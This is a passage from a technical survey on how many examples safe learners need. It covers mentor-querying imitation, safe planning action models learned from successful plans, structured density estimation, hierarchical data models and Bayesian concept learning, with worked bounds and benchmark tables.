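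An agent that only imitates the mentor does have an explicit bound. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent considers every plausible model of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It uses the leftover probability to ask the mentor. If one model gives two actions 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the agent takes the first action 50% of the time, takes the second 30% of the time, and asks the mentor 20% of the time.

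They tested this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent's choices. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Their theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step. If all the models start out equally likely, the limit here is about 2 × 10^50, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than anyone could run it. The test result is more encouraging than the theorem, but the models the imitator considered included the true one, which the authors admit is often unrealistic.

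*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent assumes that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. With this assumption alone, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if each situation is a single number and the mentor is perfectly safe. The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour also comes from a known, learnable class. Over T steps with n measurements per situation, its number of questions then grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), while its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero.

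| Measurements per situation | Share of the first million steps on which it asks | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 20 | 84% | 10^82 |

These figures ignore constants and logarithms, and a better algorithm might ask less often. This algorithm asks whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering, so it faces the same exponential growth as other learners that rely on nearness. The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

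## How many successful plans does a safe planner need to see?

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions that reach a goal, have studied an agent that can't ask questions or experiment. It learns only from recordings of plans that worked, and none of its own plans are allowed to fail. This is the closest existing theory comes to learning a tight boundary over plans. For fifty actions and a hundred yes-or-no variables, about 154,000 recordings are enough for the agent to solve most new problems, even though there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible states.

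### Deleting conditions

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, give the example of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body and probably couldn't replan after a failed action. The agent starts without knowing what its actions require or do. It gets trajectories, perhaps recorded while a person was in control, that show the full state before and after every action.

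An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold for it to work, and its effects are the facts it makes true. The learner builds a cautious version of both:

1. Assume that every action requires every possible fact and changes nothing.
2. Whenever an action worked in a state where some fact was false, delete that fact from the action's preconditions.
3. Whenever a variable had a new value after an action, add that value to the action's effects.
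4. Give the resulting rules to an ordinary planning program and carry out the plans it finds.

The worked example has one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. In the first recording, the truck starts at A and the package is at B. The truck drives to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it.

| Action | Preconditions learned from this recording | Real preconditions |
|---|---|---|
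| Drive from A to B | Truck at A, package at B | Truck at A |
| Pick up at B | Truck at B, package at B | Truck at B, package at B |
| Drive from B to C | Truck at B, package on truck | Truck at B |
| Unload at C | Truck at C, package on truck | Truck at C, package on truck |

Two of the four rules are already right, but the learner wrongly requires the package to be at B before the truck can leave A. If the package were at A instead, the planner couldn't send the truck to B. The extra conditions disappear once the learner has seen the truck make both trips with the package somewhere else.

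### Why the plans can't fail

An action works only when all its real preconditions hold, so they all held in every recorded state where it worked. The learner therefore never deletes a real precondition from its list, though the list may also contain unnecessary conditions.

The agent also has to predict what each action will do, and some effects may not be visible in the recordings. Suppose shutting the oven door also switches on the fan, but the fan was already on every time someone shut the door. The learner doesn't discover this effect. But it has never seen anyone shut the door with the fan off, so it keeps "fan on" as a precondition. It will shut the door only when the fan is already on, and correctly predict that the fan stays on. Every step therefore leads to the predicted state, and the plan reaches its goal.

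This is the closure rule applied to each action separately. Juba, Le and Stern prove in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) that no safe learner can allow more than this from the same recordings. As with other closures, its only mistakes are false rejections. A learner with no recordings allows no actions.

### How many recordings are enough?

Suppose there are A actions and X variables, each with at most d values. Stern and Juba prove that this many recordings are enough:

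m ≥ (2 ln d)(A/ε)(X + log₂(2A/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner will then solve at least a fraction 1 − ε of new solvable problems from the same source as the recordings. For 50 actions, 100 yes-or-no variables, and ε and δ of 0.05, the formula gives about 154,000 successful plans. Doubling the number of variables to 200 raises this to about 292,000, while the number of states rises from about 10^30 to about 10^60.

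The proof shows what happens to the exponential. Each action might require a given variable to be "yes", require it to be "no", or not depend on it. For 50 actions and 100 variables, that makes 3^5000 possible sets of preconditions, which is far more than the number of states. Suppose one of these sets would block a step in more than 2.5% of successful plans. Each new recording then has more than a 2.5% chance of containing such a step, and if it does, the learner deletes the condition responsible and rules out that set for good. As with the lists of forbidden combinations, ruling out all the bad sets therefore takes a number of recordings proportional to the logarithm of 3^5000, which is only about 5,500. (The other half of the 5% tolerance covers plans that use actions too rare to have been recorded.)

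The published proof leaves out the possibility that an action doesn't depend on a variable, so it counts 2^5000 sets instead of 3^5000. Correcting this raises the number of recordings required from 154,000 to about 220,000 but doesn't affect the argument.

The planner needs fewer examples because of the assumption that each action has a fixed list of required facts. If an action could depend on the state in any way, the planner would again need exponentially many examples, as any learner without assumptions does.

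The number of possible plans doesn't matter either, because the learner learns when each action works and never judges a whole plan. With fifty actions to choose from, there are about 10^34 twenty-step plans, and the planner can combine actions into sequences that nobody has recorded.

It also helps that the recordings show successful plans. Stern and Juba note that an agent exploring on its own may have to try exponentially many paths, even in simple environments. A lock with a twenty-digit combination has 10^20 possible codes, but one recording of someone opening it shows the correct code.

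### When the planner finds nothing

Any plan the planner produces will work, even on problems unlike those in the recordings. The guarantee that it solves 95% of problems holds only for problems from the source that produced the recordings, so a planner that learned from recordings of people making burritos has no such guarantee for making soup. If the people or programs in the recordings could solve only some of the solvable problems, the 95% applies to the ones they could solve.

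When the planner finds no plan, the user can't be sure none exists. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 problems are solvable and the planner misses 5% of those. It then fails on 45 solvable problems and 100 unsolvable ones, so 31% of its failures are false rejections. If only half the problems were solvable, about 5% of its failures would be false rejections.

An agent can reduce this uncertainty by learning a second, permissive set of rules alongside the cautious ones, as in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024). The permissive rules allow everything that might still work. If even they lead to no plan, the problem is unsolvable. If they lead to a plan and the cautious rules don't, the plan might not work, but the agent could show it to a person.

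### One rule for many objects

In the truck example, "drive from A to B" and "drive from B to C" are unrelated actions. The number of such actions grows quickly as objects are added, and rules learned with eight blocks don't cover a ninth. Juba and colleagues therefore learn "lifted" rules, which apply to every object of a given type. For example, one rule covers driving any truck between any two locations.

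A lifted rule can mention only the objects that take part in the action. For driving, these are the truck, the starting point and the destination, so the package's position can't become a condition. The learner gets the correct rule for every truck and every pair of locations from one recording of a truck driving from A to B and then to C.

To get the number of recordings, count the facts that each action's rule could mention, add up the counts for all the actions, and call the total L. The requirement is then

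m ≥ (2L ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε

Juba and colleagues count six such facts in their truck example, which gives 324 recordings with ε and δ of 0.05. Treating the package's location as a separate kind of fact from the truck's adds two more facts and raises the figure to 412. Neither figure depends on the number of locations.

The learner needed far fewer in experiments on twelve domains (standard types of planning problem) from the International Planning Competition. It recovered the real rules from a single recording in eleven domains and from two recordings in the other, which involves parking cars. For a puzzle in which two robots paint a floor of 5 × 4 tiles, it needed 16 recorded steps, while FAMA, a competing program that doesn't guarantee safety, needed 52.

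In their largest delivery problem, counting every combination of objects separately gives 870 yes-or-no facts and 3,600 actions. Lifting reduces the number of actions to three.

| Method | Recordings for the delivery problem |
|---|---|
| Separate rules for every combination of objects (bound) | About 89 million |
| Lifted rules (bound) | Fewer than 17,000 |
| Lifted rules (experiment) | 1 |

The bounds are much higher than the experimental result because they have to hold for any source of problems, including one where an important situation comes up in only one plan in twenty, and because a single recording contains many steps. The experimenters already had the real rules, so they could stop as soon as the learned rules matched them, but designers who don't have those rules can't tell when one recording has been enough.

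The twelve domains also suit the method because no action in them uses the same object in two roles. If an action did, the learner might not be able to tell which role an effect belonged to. Juba and colleagues describe an extended version that allows an action only when this ambiguity makes no difference, but preparing its rules for the planner can take exponential time.

### Effects that depend on circumstances

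The number of examples needed grows much faster if an action's effects depend on the state. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. The paper proves that the number of recordings any safe learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of facts that jointly trigger such an effect.

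If a reaction might depend on any three facts about a patient, a safe learner can't treat a new patient until it has seen enough others to rule out every threesome that might be dangerous for this one. Their method does this, provided that someone sets a limit on how many facts can matter together. For the earlier case of 100 facts and 50 actions, with ε and δ of 0.05, their formula gives these numbers:

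| Most facts that can jointly trigger an effect | Recordings that are enough |
|---|---|
| None (effects never depend on the state) | About 220,000 |
| 1 | About 75 million |
| 2 | About 10 billion |
| 3 | About 800 billion |

These are upper bounds and probably very loose. But better analysis can't remove the exponential growth, which happens for the same reason as it did with substances that are dangerous only in combination. In tests on six benchmark domains that met the method's assumptions, a few observations were often enough to recover the real rules. Lifting helps here too, because the facts that can trigger an effect must involve the action's own objects or, in some domains, every object of a certain type.

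### Conditions on numbers

Many real preconditions involve quantities. Pouring from a jug into a pot without spilling requires the amount in the jug, x, to be at most the space left in the pot, y. Unless the learner knows in advance how x and y are related, no fixed number of successful pours guarantees that it will learn this condition.

Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, prove that no finite number of successful plans can guarantee that a safe planner will solve nearly all new problems if preconditions can include comparisons such as "x is at most y". They turn learning from positive examples into a planning problem by treating each good case as a state in which a single action, "approve", worked. A safe learner's preconditions for "approve" must exclude every bad case, and if the planner also solves nearly all new problems, they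 must include nearly all the good cases. If a finite number of plans were enough, the planner could therefore learn from positive examples alone any kind of rule that its preconditions can express. But "x is at most y" describes a half-plane, and half-planes can't be learned that way.

Designers who know that only the difference between x and y matters can avoid the problem by giving the learner y − x as a single measurement, just as they could give it the total salt in a burrito.

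### The convex hull

Without such knowledge, a learner can still be safe if it gives up the guarantee of solving most problems. N-SAM, a method from Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, assumes that an action's numerical preconditions are linear inequalities that must all hold. It collects the states where the action worked and accepts every state inside their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them. In two dimensions, this is the rubber-band polygon from the half-plane example. Under this assumption, an action that works in two states also works in any state on the straight line between them, so the hull contains no bad states.

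Effects are easier to learn. If an action changes each of n numbers by a linear formula, n + 1 affinely independent observations determine the formula exactly. For three numbers, this means four states that don't all lie in one plane. N-SAM also needs n + 1 such states before it can build a hull with any volume, and it forbids the action completely until it has them.

In a domain called Farmland, for example, moving a worker from one farm to a neighbouring one requires at least one worker at the first farm. The learner tracks the number of workers at each farm and a cost, and it has seen the move work in three states:

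| Workers at first farm | Workers at second farm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

With three numbers, N-SAM needs four states, so it doesn't allow the move even in the three states where the move worked. An improved version, N-SAM*, builds its hull within the plane that contains the observations. Here it requires the second farm to be empty and the other two numbers to lie within the triangle formed by the three observed states.

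Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues prove that no safe method with the same recordings and assumptions can allow the action in a state that N-SAM* rejects. N-SAM* still allows little. One of the new states it allows has 1.5 workers at the first farm. If workers and costs come only in whole numbers, the triangle contains only the three observed states. The real rule depends on one number, but the learner can't rule out that the other two matter too.

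### What the benchmarks found

They tested both methods on ten benchmark domains, training on up to 80 recordings. They also compared the methods with PlanMiner, a program that learns numerical rules without guaranteeing safety. The table gives results for six domains with the most recordings reported. A "workable step" is an action in a state where it would really succeed.

| Domain | Most numbers relevant to one action | Workable steps N-SAM* allowed | Workable steps PlanMiner allowed | PlanMiner plans that failed |
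|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 3 | 64% | 100% | 31% |
| Depots | 4 | 36% | 100% | 4% |
| Farmland | 3 | 35% | 90% | 75% |
| Sailing | 3 | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Satellite | 6 | 13% | None (timed out) | 1% (from smaller training sets) |
| Minecraft | 6 | 3% | None (crashed) | No plans |

Every step that N-SAM* allowed would have worked, and none of its plans failed. In Farmland, 43% of the steps that PlanMiner allowed would not have worked.

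N-SAM* solved more problems than PlanMiner in Counters, Farmland and Sailing, even though it allowed far fewer workable steps. A planner needs only one route to its goal, so it can often manage without most of the steps that would work, but a single wrongly allowed step can ruin a plan. PlanMiner did better in Depots, where its rules were nearly always right and allowing more steps helped.

N-SAM* also kept some accidental conditions. The goal in Minecraft was to make a pogo stick, and the recordings ended when the player had one. The player therefore had no pogo stick before any recorded action, and N-SAM* made not having one a precondition of every action. After making its first pogo stick, the agent could do nothing else. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would all end at the same point.

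N-SAM* improved on N-SAM most when recordings were scarce. In Zenotravel, a domain about passenger flights, N-SAM* allowed 56% of workable steps after four recordings, while N-SAM allowed none.

### Hulls in many dimensions

When each state is described by many numbers, the convex hull of the recorded states covers almost none of the region where an action works. Suppose this region is a ball in d dimensions, one for each number. For each recorded state, draw a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the centre of the region to that state. Together, these smaller balls contain the hull. Each has at most half the radius of the region, and so at most 1/2^d of its volume. The hull of n recorded states therefore covers at most n/2^d of the region, wherever the states are placed.

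With forty numbers, a million examples cover less than a millionth of the ball. If new states are spread evenly through it, the learner rejects more than 99.9999% of the states where the action would work. Covering half the ball would take at least 550 billion examples. If designers knew that each number had a separate range, about 12,000 examples would be enough for ε and δ of 0.05.

Computing the hulls is also a problem. The software can't handle more than eight dimensions, and its running time grows exponentially with their number. In Zenotravel, products of pairs of numbers can matter, so an action may involve as many as 54 quantities. The experimenters had to tell the learner which were relevant, leaving at most five. This difficulty didn't arise in most of the other domains because lifted rules consider only the numbers attached to an action's own objects.

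### What the recordings have to show

The methods described so far assume that the recordings show every relevant fact. Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, point out that if one fact is always hidden, a safe learner can never allow any action, because any action might depend on that fact. Learning is still possible if facts are only sometimes hidden. If the learner has at least probability η of seeing an unnecessary condition's value both before and after the action whenever that condition is false, it needs 1/η times as many recordings. For the example with 50 actions and 100 facts, if each fact is independently visible half the time, η is 1/4 and about 880,000 recordings are enough.

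A fact missing from the learner's vocabulary is more dangerous than one known to be hidden, because the learner can't detect the gap and so doesn't refuse to act. If every recorded cook used fresh beans and no variable describes freshness, the learner will allow cooking with spoiled ones.

Mistakes in the recordings can also break the guarantee, because the learner never restores a condition it has deleted. Suppose an action requires the gas to be off, but a sensor wrongly reports it as on in one recording out of a thousand. If the action appears in 10,000 recordings, the learner is almost certain to delete the condition, so more data makes it less safe. Juba and colleagues think their method could be adapted to random errors if the error rate is known, but it would then be safe only with high probability. Actions with random outcomes also require a different goal. Juba and Stern (2022),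 in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, aim for a success rate similar to that of the people or programs in the recordings.

More recent work needs less information from the recordings. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) and *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions* (2026) use recordings that omit parts of both the actions and the states. In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026), a neural network infers the intermediate states from images, but it is still given the first and last states and the vocabulary of facts and actions. This method looks for the rules that make the images most likely, whereas a safe learner allows only what every rule consistent with the recordings allows. Using images with the deletion method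 would also bring back the sensor problem, because the network will sometimes misread them.

Another option is to let the agent experiment. In *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026), agents learn by taking 25 steps in each of up to ten practice problems. That may be fine in a simulator, but a surgical robot can't safely try actions on a patient to find out which ones fail.

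### What "safe" means here

In all this work, a safe plan is one that can be carried out and has the predicted result. A plan to make a poisoned burrito is safe in this sense if every step works and the burrito comes out poisoned as predicted. The guarantee is still useful, because designers can forbid poison as part of the goal and rely on the planner's predictions to enforce the ban. But they have to think of the ban themselves, which a tight boundary was supposed to make unnecessary.

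The same deletion rule could also learn some of these bans from the recordings, because it keeps any condition that always held when people took an action, whatever the reason. If nobody in the recordings ever heats oil while a child is alone in the kitchen, the learner will keep "no child alone in the kitchen" as a precondition, even though the stove would still work. The safety proof still applies if "works" means "works and is acceptable", provided that acceptability can also be written as a list of required facts for each action. The 220,000 recordings would then be enough to learn both what is possible and what is acceptable, but the people in them would have to behave acceptably every time, because a single lapse would permanently delete the condition it violated.

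## How much do known dependencies within a state or plan save?

The safe planner relies on the strong assumption that each action has a fixed list of required facts. A weaker assumption is that each variable in a state or plan depends directly on only a few others. If each step of a twenty-step plan depends directly only on the step before, a learner needs about 200,000 examples, instead of 10^22, to learn how common each good plan is. But a learner can know fairly accurately which plans are common and still accept a huge number of fatal ones, so this saving doesn't by itself produce a tight boundary.

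### Taking a graph apart

A graph can show these dependencies, with a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that depend on each other directly. A plan in which each step depends only on the one before forms a chain. Steps 1 and 3 are still related, but only through step 2, so a learner that knows step 2 learns nothing more about step 3 from step 1.

Vandermeulen and colleagues measure how easily such a graph falls apart. In each round, remove one dot from every connected piece. The graph's resilience, r, is the smallest number of rounds that removes everything. A chain of seven steps takes three rounds:

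1. Remove step 4, which leaves steps 1 to 3 and steps 5 to 7.
2. Remove steps 2 and 6, which leaves four separate steps.
3. Remove all four.

A chain of fifteen steps takes only one more round. If every variable is connected to every other, removing one never splits the graph, so r equals the number of variables.

Without a graph, learning a smooth density to within ε took about (1/ε)^(d+2) examples for d variables. With a graph, the exponent falls to r + 2. When the learner knows the value of a removed variable, the pieces on either side of it are independent, so it can learn them separately. It then has to consider combinations of at most r variables, one from each round, instead of all d. The learner doesn't need to know the graph, only an upper limit on r.

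The full bound, leaving out a logarithm and assuming that the density's slope is at most 1, is

r d^(r/2+1) / ε^(r+2)

The table applies it with an error of 0.1.

| Plan or state | Variables | r | (1/ε)^(r+2) | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential plan | 20 | 5 | 10^7 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Longer sequential plan | 1,023 | 10 | 10^12 | 10^31 |
| Hierarchical plan (one goal, ten subgoals, ten steps for each) | 111 | 3 | 10^5 | 4 × 10^10 |
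| Spatial state (a floor of 7 × 7 squares) | 49 | at most 15 | 10^17 | 3 × 10^32 |

For a chain, r grows with the logarithm of the length. For a hierarchy, r is at most the number of levels, however many steps each subgoal has. A grid is harder to take apart because splitting the floor in two means removing a whole column of seven squares, one per round. In general, r for a grid grows with the square root of the number of squares.

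The hierarchical figure applies when the recordings include the goal and subgoals. If they include only the hundred individual steps, those steps can all depend on one another through the hidden goal, and r can rise from 3 to 100. Plans also take more examples to learn when steps depend on more than the one before. If each step in the longer plan depends directly on the previous three, the paper's limit on r rises from 10 to 27.

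### Counting a chain directly

The figure of 10^31 examples for the longer plan is much too high. The proof cuts each variable into about 320 slices and considers combinations of up to ten variables, which gives up to 1,023 × 320^10 numbers to learn. A chain can be described with only the probability of each slice at one step given each slice at the step before. The learner then has 1,023 × 320², or about 100 million, numbers to learn, and roughly 10^10 examples are enough.

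Plans with discrete actions need no slicing, so with k possible actions and T steps, a chain has about T × k² probabilities to learn. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016) shows that for n yes-or-no variables, each depending directly on at most d others, about 2^d n/ε² examples are enough, and that no method can do much better. For variables with k values, the factor 2^d becomes k^(d+1), and *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (2019) shows that this is also close to the best possible. That paper extends its bounds to networks with hidden variables, such as unrecorded subgoals.

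For a plan with twenty steps and ten actions, these results give roughly 2,000/ε² examples, or 200,000 for an error ε of 0.1. At the same error, a plan of 1,023 steps needs about 10 million.

Two networks with the same limit on direct dependencies can have very different numbers of probabilities to learn, so *Learnability of Parameter-Bounded Bayes Nets* (2024) counts the probabilities themselves. For example, a network of forty yes-or-no variables, each with at most ten direct dependencies, may have about 1,000 probabilities or about 41,000.

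A chain of whole states has too many probabilities to learn. A state with forty yes-or-no variables has 2^40 possible values, so each step would have about 10^24 probabilities, one for each pair of consecutive states. The learner also has to use the dependencies within the state. If each variable at each of twenty steps depends directly on at most three earlier ones, there are 800 variables with up to eight probabilities each, and about 640,000 examples are enough.

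### A better exponent with a hidden cost

A follow-up, *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024), replaces resilience with the size of the largest clique. A clique is a group of variables that all depend on one another directly, and a chain or tree of any size has no clique larger than two. For a largest clique of size c, the best possible exponent is about c + 2, and a neural network can provably achieve c + 4. At an error of 0.1, a chain of any length would then need on the order of 10^4 examples, or 10^6 with the network, before constants.

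Known dependencies also reduce the number of examples needed for images. In a sample of 100 small photographs, pixels four columns apart looked almost independent when the researchers held a neighbouring pixel's value roughly fixed. If direct dependence is allowed only between pixels up to two rows and two columns apart, the largest clique has 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels. Even the best possible rate would still require about 10^11 images.

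"Dimension-independent" describes only how the error shrinks as examples accumulate, and the constants can still be enormous. The proof for neural networks multiplies part of the error by C^(q−1), where q is the number of cliques that no larger clique contains and C exceeds the largest of the factors that make up the density. A chain of 1,023 variables has 1,022 such cliques, so with C = 2 the multiplier is about 10^307. The direct count for a chain shows that the number of examples actually needed is far smaller than this multiplier implies.

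The theorem also requires the density to be positive everywhere, so every possible combination of values must have some chance of occurring. This rules out the case that matters most for a tight boundary, where some combinations never occur. For example, good burritos never contain a lethal dose of toxin, so their density is zero at lethal doses.

### Scores built from small parts

Structure can also lie in the rule that scores a plan. Suppose a recipe's quality depends on twenty measurements, but only through a series of simple steps that each combine two numbers. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved that deep networks can learn such functions at close to the best possible rate. If each step combines at most t numbers and has a limited slope, about (1/ε)^(t+2) examples are enough for a typical error of ε, ignoring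 constants. At an error of 0.1, the recipe would take about 10^4 examples, compared with 10^22 for an arbitrary function of twenty measurements.

The hardest part sets the rate, so one part that combines twenty unrelated numbers would remove the advantage, however simple the others were. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) extends this result to parts whose inputs lie on a low-dimensional set, so a part that combines many numbers may still be manageable if those numbers vary together.

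Schmidt-Hieber's limit on the number of nonzero weights in the network also includes a constant factor, which is 141(t + 2)^(t+3) for parts with limited slope. This is about 144,000 for t = 2 and 10^33 for t = 20. The theorem concerns networks that fit the data nearly as well as possible, and doesn't show that ordinary training will find one.

### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, tested what training does find, using a family of artificial tasks they invented called the random hierarchy model. In a kitchen version, each label, such as "burrito" or "soup", has m possible outlines, and each outline is a list of s parts. Each part has m versions made of s smaller parts, and so on for L levels, down to individual steps. No list of parts stands for two different things. The network is given only the steps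 and the label, and has to learn the structure between them.

A plan then has d = s^L steps. With n labels, the number of examples the networks needed was about

n m^L = n d^(ln m / ln s)

For fixed m and s, this grows as a power of the plan's length, while the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The table uses eight labels, eight versions of everything and two parts per list.

| Levels | Steps | Possible plans | Examples needed |
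|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 17 million | about 4,100 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | about 33,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.9 × 10^28 | about 260,000 |

In the experiments, a network counted as having learned the task when its error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The number of examples needed by convolutional networks with one more layer than the hierarchy had levels closely followed the formula. Networks with only two layers needed a substantial share of all possible inputs.

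The deep networks succeeded by grouping synonyms. If "chop, fry" and "slice, roast" are two versions of "prepare the vegetables", they appear equally often with each label, so a network can learn to treat them as the same. To do this, it has to distinguish real differences in frequency from chance variation. If there are v kinds of part at each level, the relative size of a real difference is about √(mv/m^L), and the chance variation after P examples is about √(nmv/P). The two are equal when P = n m^L, which is the number of examples the networks needed.

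In these tasks, changing one step can change the label, every step matters, and in the table's examples every sequence of steps is possible. The result is therefore more relevant to plans than the bounds that assume smoothness.

But the networks need groups of steps to give partial clues about the label. Cagnetta and colleagues also built versions of the task in which every group of steps appears equally often with every label. In many cases, deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Parity is the simplest task of this kind. A danger that arises only from a particular combination of steps, with no clue in any smaller group, could be just as hard for a trained network to detect.

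### New combinations from good examples alone

Every sequence in the table's examples has a label, so there are no invalid plans for a boundary to exclude. A generative model's task is closer to the tight-boundary problem, because it trains only on valid sequences and has to produce new ones. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data by removing it step by step. With v kinds of part at each level, these models needed about v m^(L+1) examples.

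*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) uses a hierarchy with four levels, six kinds of part, four versions of each and two parts per list. The formula gives about 6,100 examples, ignoring constants, and the paper reports that 20,000 are enough for the model to generalise. The hierarchy allows 6.44 billion valid sequences of sixteen symbols, so the model can learn the rules after seeing about three in every million.

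Valid sequences are also rare. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) measures how strict such a hierarchy is by the fraction of possible lists its rules allow. Here the fraction is two-thirds, and a sequence has to follow the rules at fifteen places, so only (2/3)^15, or 0.23%, of all sequences are valid. With ten levels instead of four, sequences would have 1,024 symbols and only one in 10^180 would be valid, but the formula puts the number of examples needed at just 25 million.

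Models learn the rules from the bottom up. Each level takes about m times as many examples as the one below, and *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports that the number of training steps grows by the same factor. With too few examples, a model produces sequences that are right in each small section but wrong as a whole. For example, a recipe might describe frying and folding correctly but put folding the burrito before cooking the beans. Favero and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ordinary text. After training on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), their model combined words correctly over short stretches but didn't write coherent sentences. After ten billion, the coherent stretches were longer.

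They count the top-level rules as learned when half of the generated sequences obey them, which is much too weak a standard for a safe planner. More examples should raise that share, but the formula doesn't give the number needed to reach 99.99%.

### Distant dependencies in real language

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to real text without assuming a particular hierarchy. Tokens further apart are less strongly related, so a model needs more text to distinguish the relationship from chance. Using context ten times as long takes about 58 times as much text for a collection of simple children's stories and about 76 times as much for Wikipedia articles.

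They also predict how fast a model's average prediction error falls towards the lowest achievable level. Halving the gap to that level takes roughly 40 times as much text for the stories and 140 times as much for Wikipedia. The predictions matched the small language models trained in the study, although the usable context in those tests was only a few tens of tokens.

If plans behave the same way, a model will learn late that someone who lights the gas at step 3 must turn it off before leaving at step 200. Missing this rule may barely raise the model's average error, because most steps depend mainly on what happened recently.

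### Accurate on average, wrong at the boundary

Suppose 10^15 of the 10^20 possible twenty-step plans are good, and the good ones are equally common. A learner estimates the probability of every plan with a total variation error of 0.1, then accepts any plan whose estimated probability is at least half that of a good plan. It might wrongly reject up to 20% of the good plans. It might also accept up to 2 × 10^14 bad ones, because the error allows bad plans a total estimated probability of 0.1. The bound limits how many bad plans the learner accepts, but not how harmful they are or whether a planner will choose one.

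A learner can have a low total error and still be wrong about rare situations. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021) uses a bound that weights each mistaken probability by how often the relevant circumstances arise. If oil catches fire in one of 10,000 recorded plans, a learner could be completely wrong about what to do next and add at most 0.0001 to its total error. Reducing the total error to that level for the twenty-step chain would take about 200 billion examples instead of 200,000.

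Small local errors can also make whole sequences invalid. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) studies sequences generated from a hidden tree of colours with strict rules about which colours can go together. Under certain conditions, a model that generates each symbol from a limited number of previous ones will almost always produce a sequence that no valid colouring could produce. To sample faithfully, such a model needs a context that grows in proportion to the sequence's length. A model that can also write down intermediate reasoning needs working memory that grows only logarithmically with the length.

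Designers can guarantee no false acceptances by making the assumption about the rule instead of the distribution of good plans. Suppose a plan is bad exactly when it contains a forbidden pair of neighbouring actions, and the forbidden pairs can differ from step to step. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 1,900 possible pairs. As with dangerous pairs of substances, the closure rule accepts no bad plans, and about 26,000 examples of good plans are enough to give 95% confidence that it rejects at most 5% of good plans.

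This guarantee fails if the danger depends on something that happened earlier. In "light the gas, fry, fold, serve, leave", every pair of neighbouring steps may occur in some good plan, so the learner accepts the whole sequence even though the gas is still on. If the recordings include whether the gas is on at each step, the learner can instead forbid leaving while it is on, because no good plan does that.

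## Can people and trained networks learn narrow concepts from few examples?

People can learn some narrow concepts from three or four positive examples, without seeing any negative ones, and trained neural networks can learn to tell two new categories apart from a few pictures. In both cases, most of the learning happened earlier, when the person or network acquired plausible rules or useful features, and a few examples are enough only to choose among them.

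### Why narrow rules win quickly

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum explains this speed by assuming that people treat good examples as random draws from the concept. If a rule accepts s equally likely cases, the probability of drawing any particular sequence of n of them is (1/s)^n. When two rules fit the same examples, the narrower rule gives them a higher probability, and the ratio between the two probabilities grows exponentially with n. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

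In the number game, 3, 5, 13 and 19 were in the set. The table compares how probable each rule makes those four examples.

| Rule | Numbers it accepts | Probability of the examples, compared with "primes between 3 and 19" |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers up to 100 | 50 | 2,600 times lower |
| Odd numbers between 3 and 19 | 9 | 2.7 times lower |
| Primes between 3 and 19 | 7 | the same |
| The bare list | 4 | 9.4 times higher |

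The figure of 2,600 is (50/7)^4. Four random odd numbers under 100 would rarely all be primes below 20, so the examples are strong evidence against the broad rule. They are very weak evidence against "odd numbers between 3 and 19", and they favour the bare list of examples over every other rule.

The size principle therefore favours tight rules but not simple ones. A preference for simple rules has to come from the prior, which is how plausible the learner considers each rule before seeing any examples. Murphy's *Bayesian concept learning* (2006) gives the example of "powers of two except 32". That rule makes the examples 2, 8, 16 and 64 about twice as probable as "powers of two" does, but few people would consider it natural. To judge a new number, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the rules that accept it.

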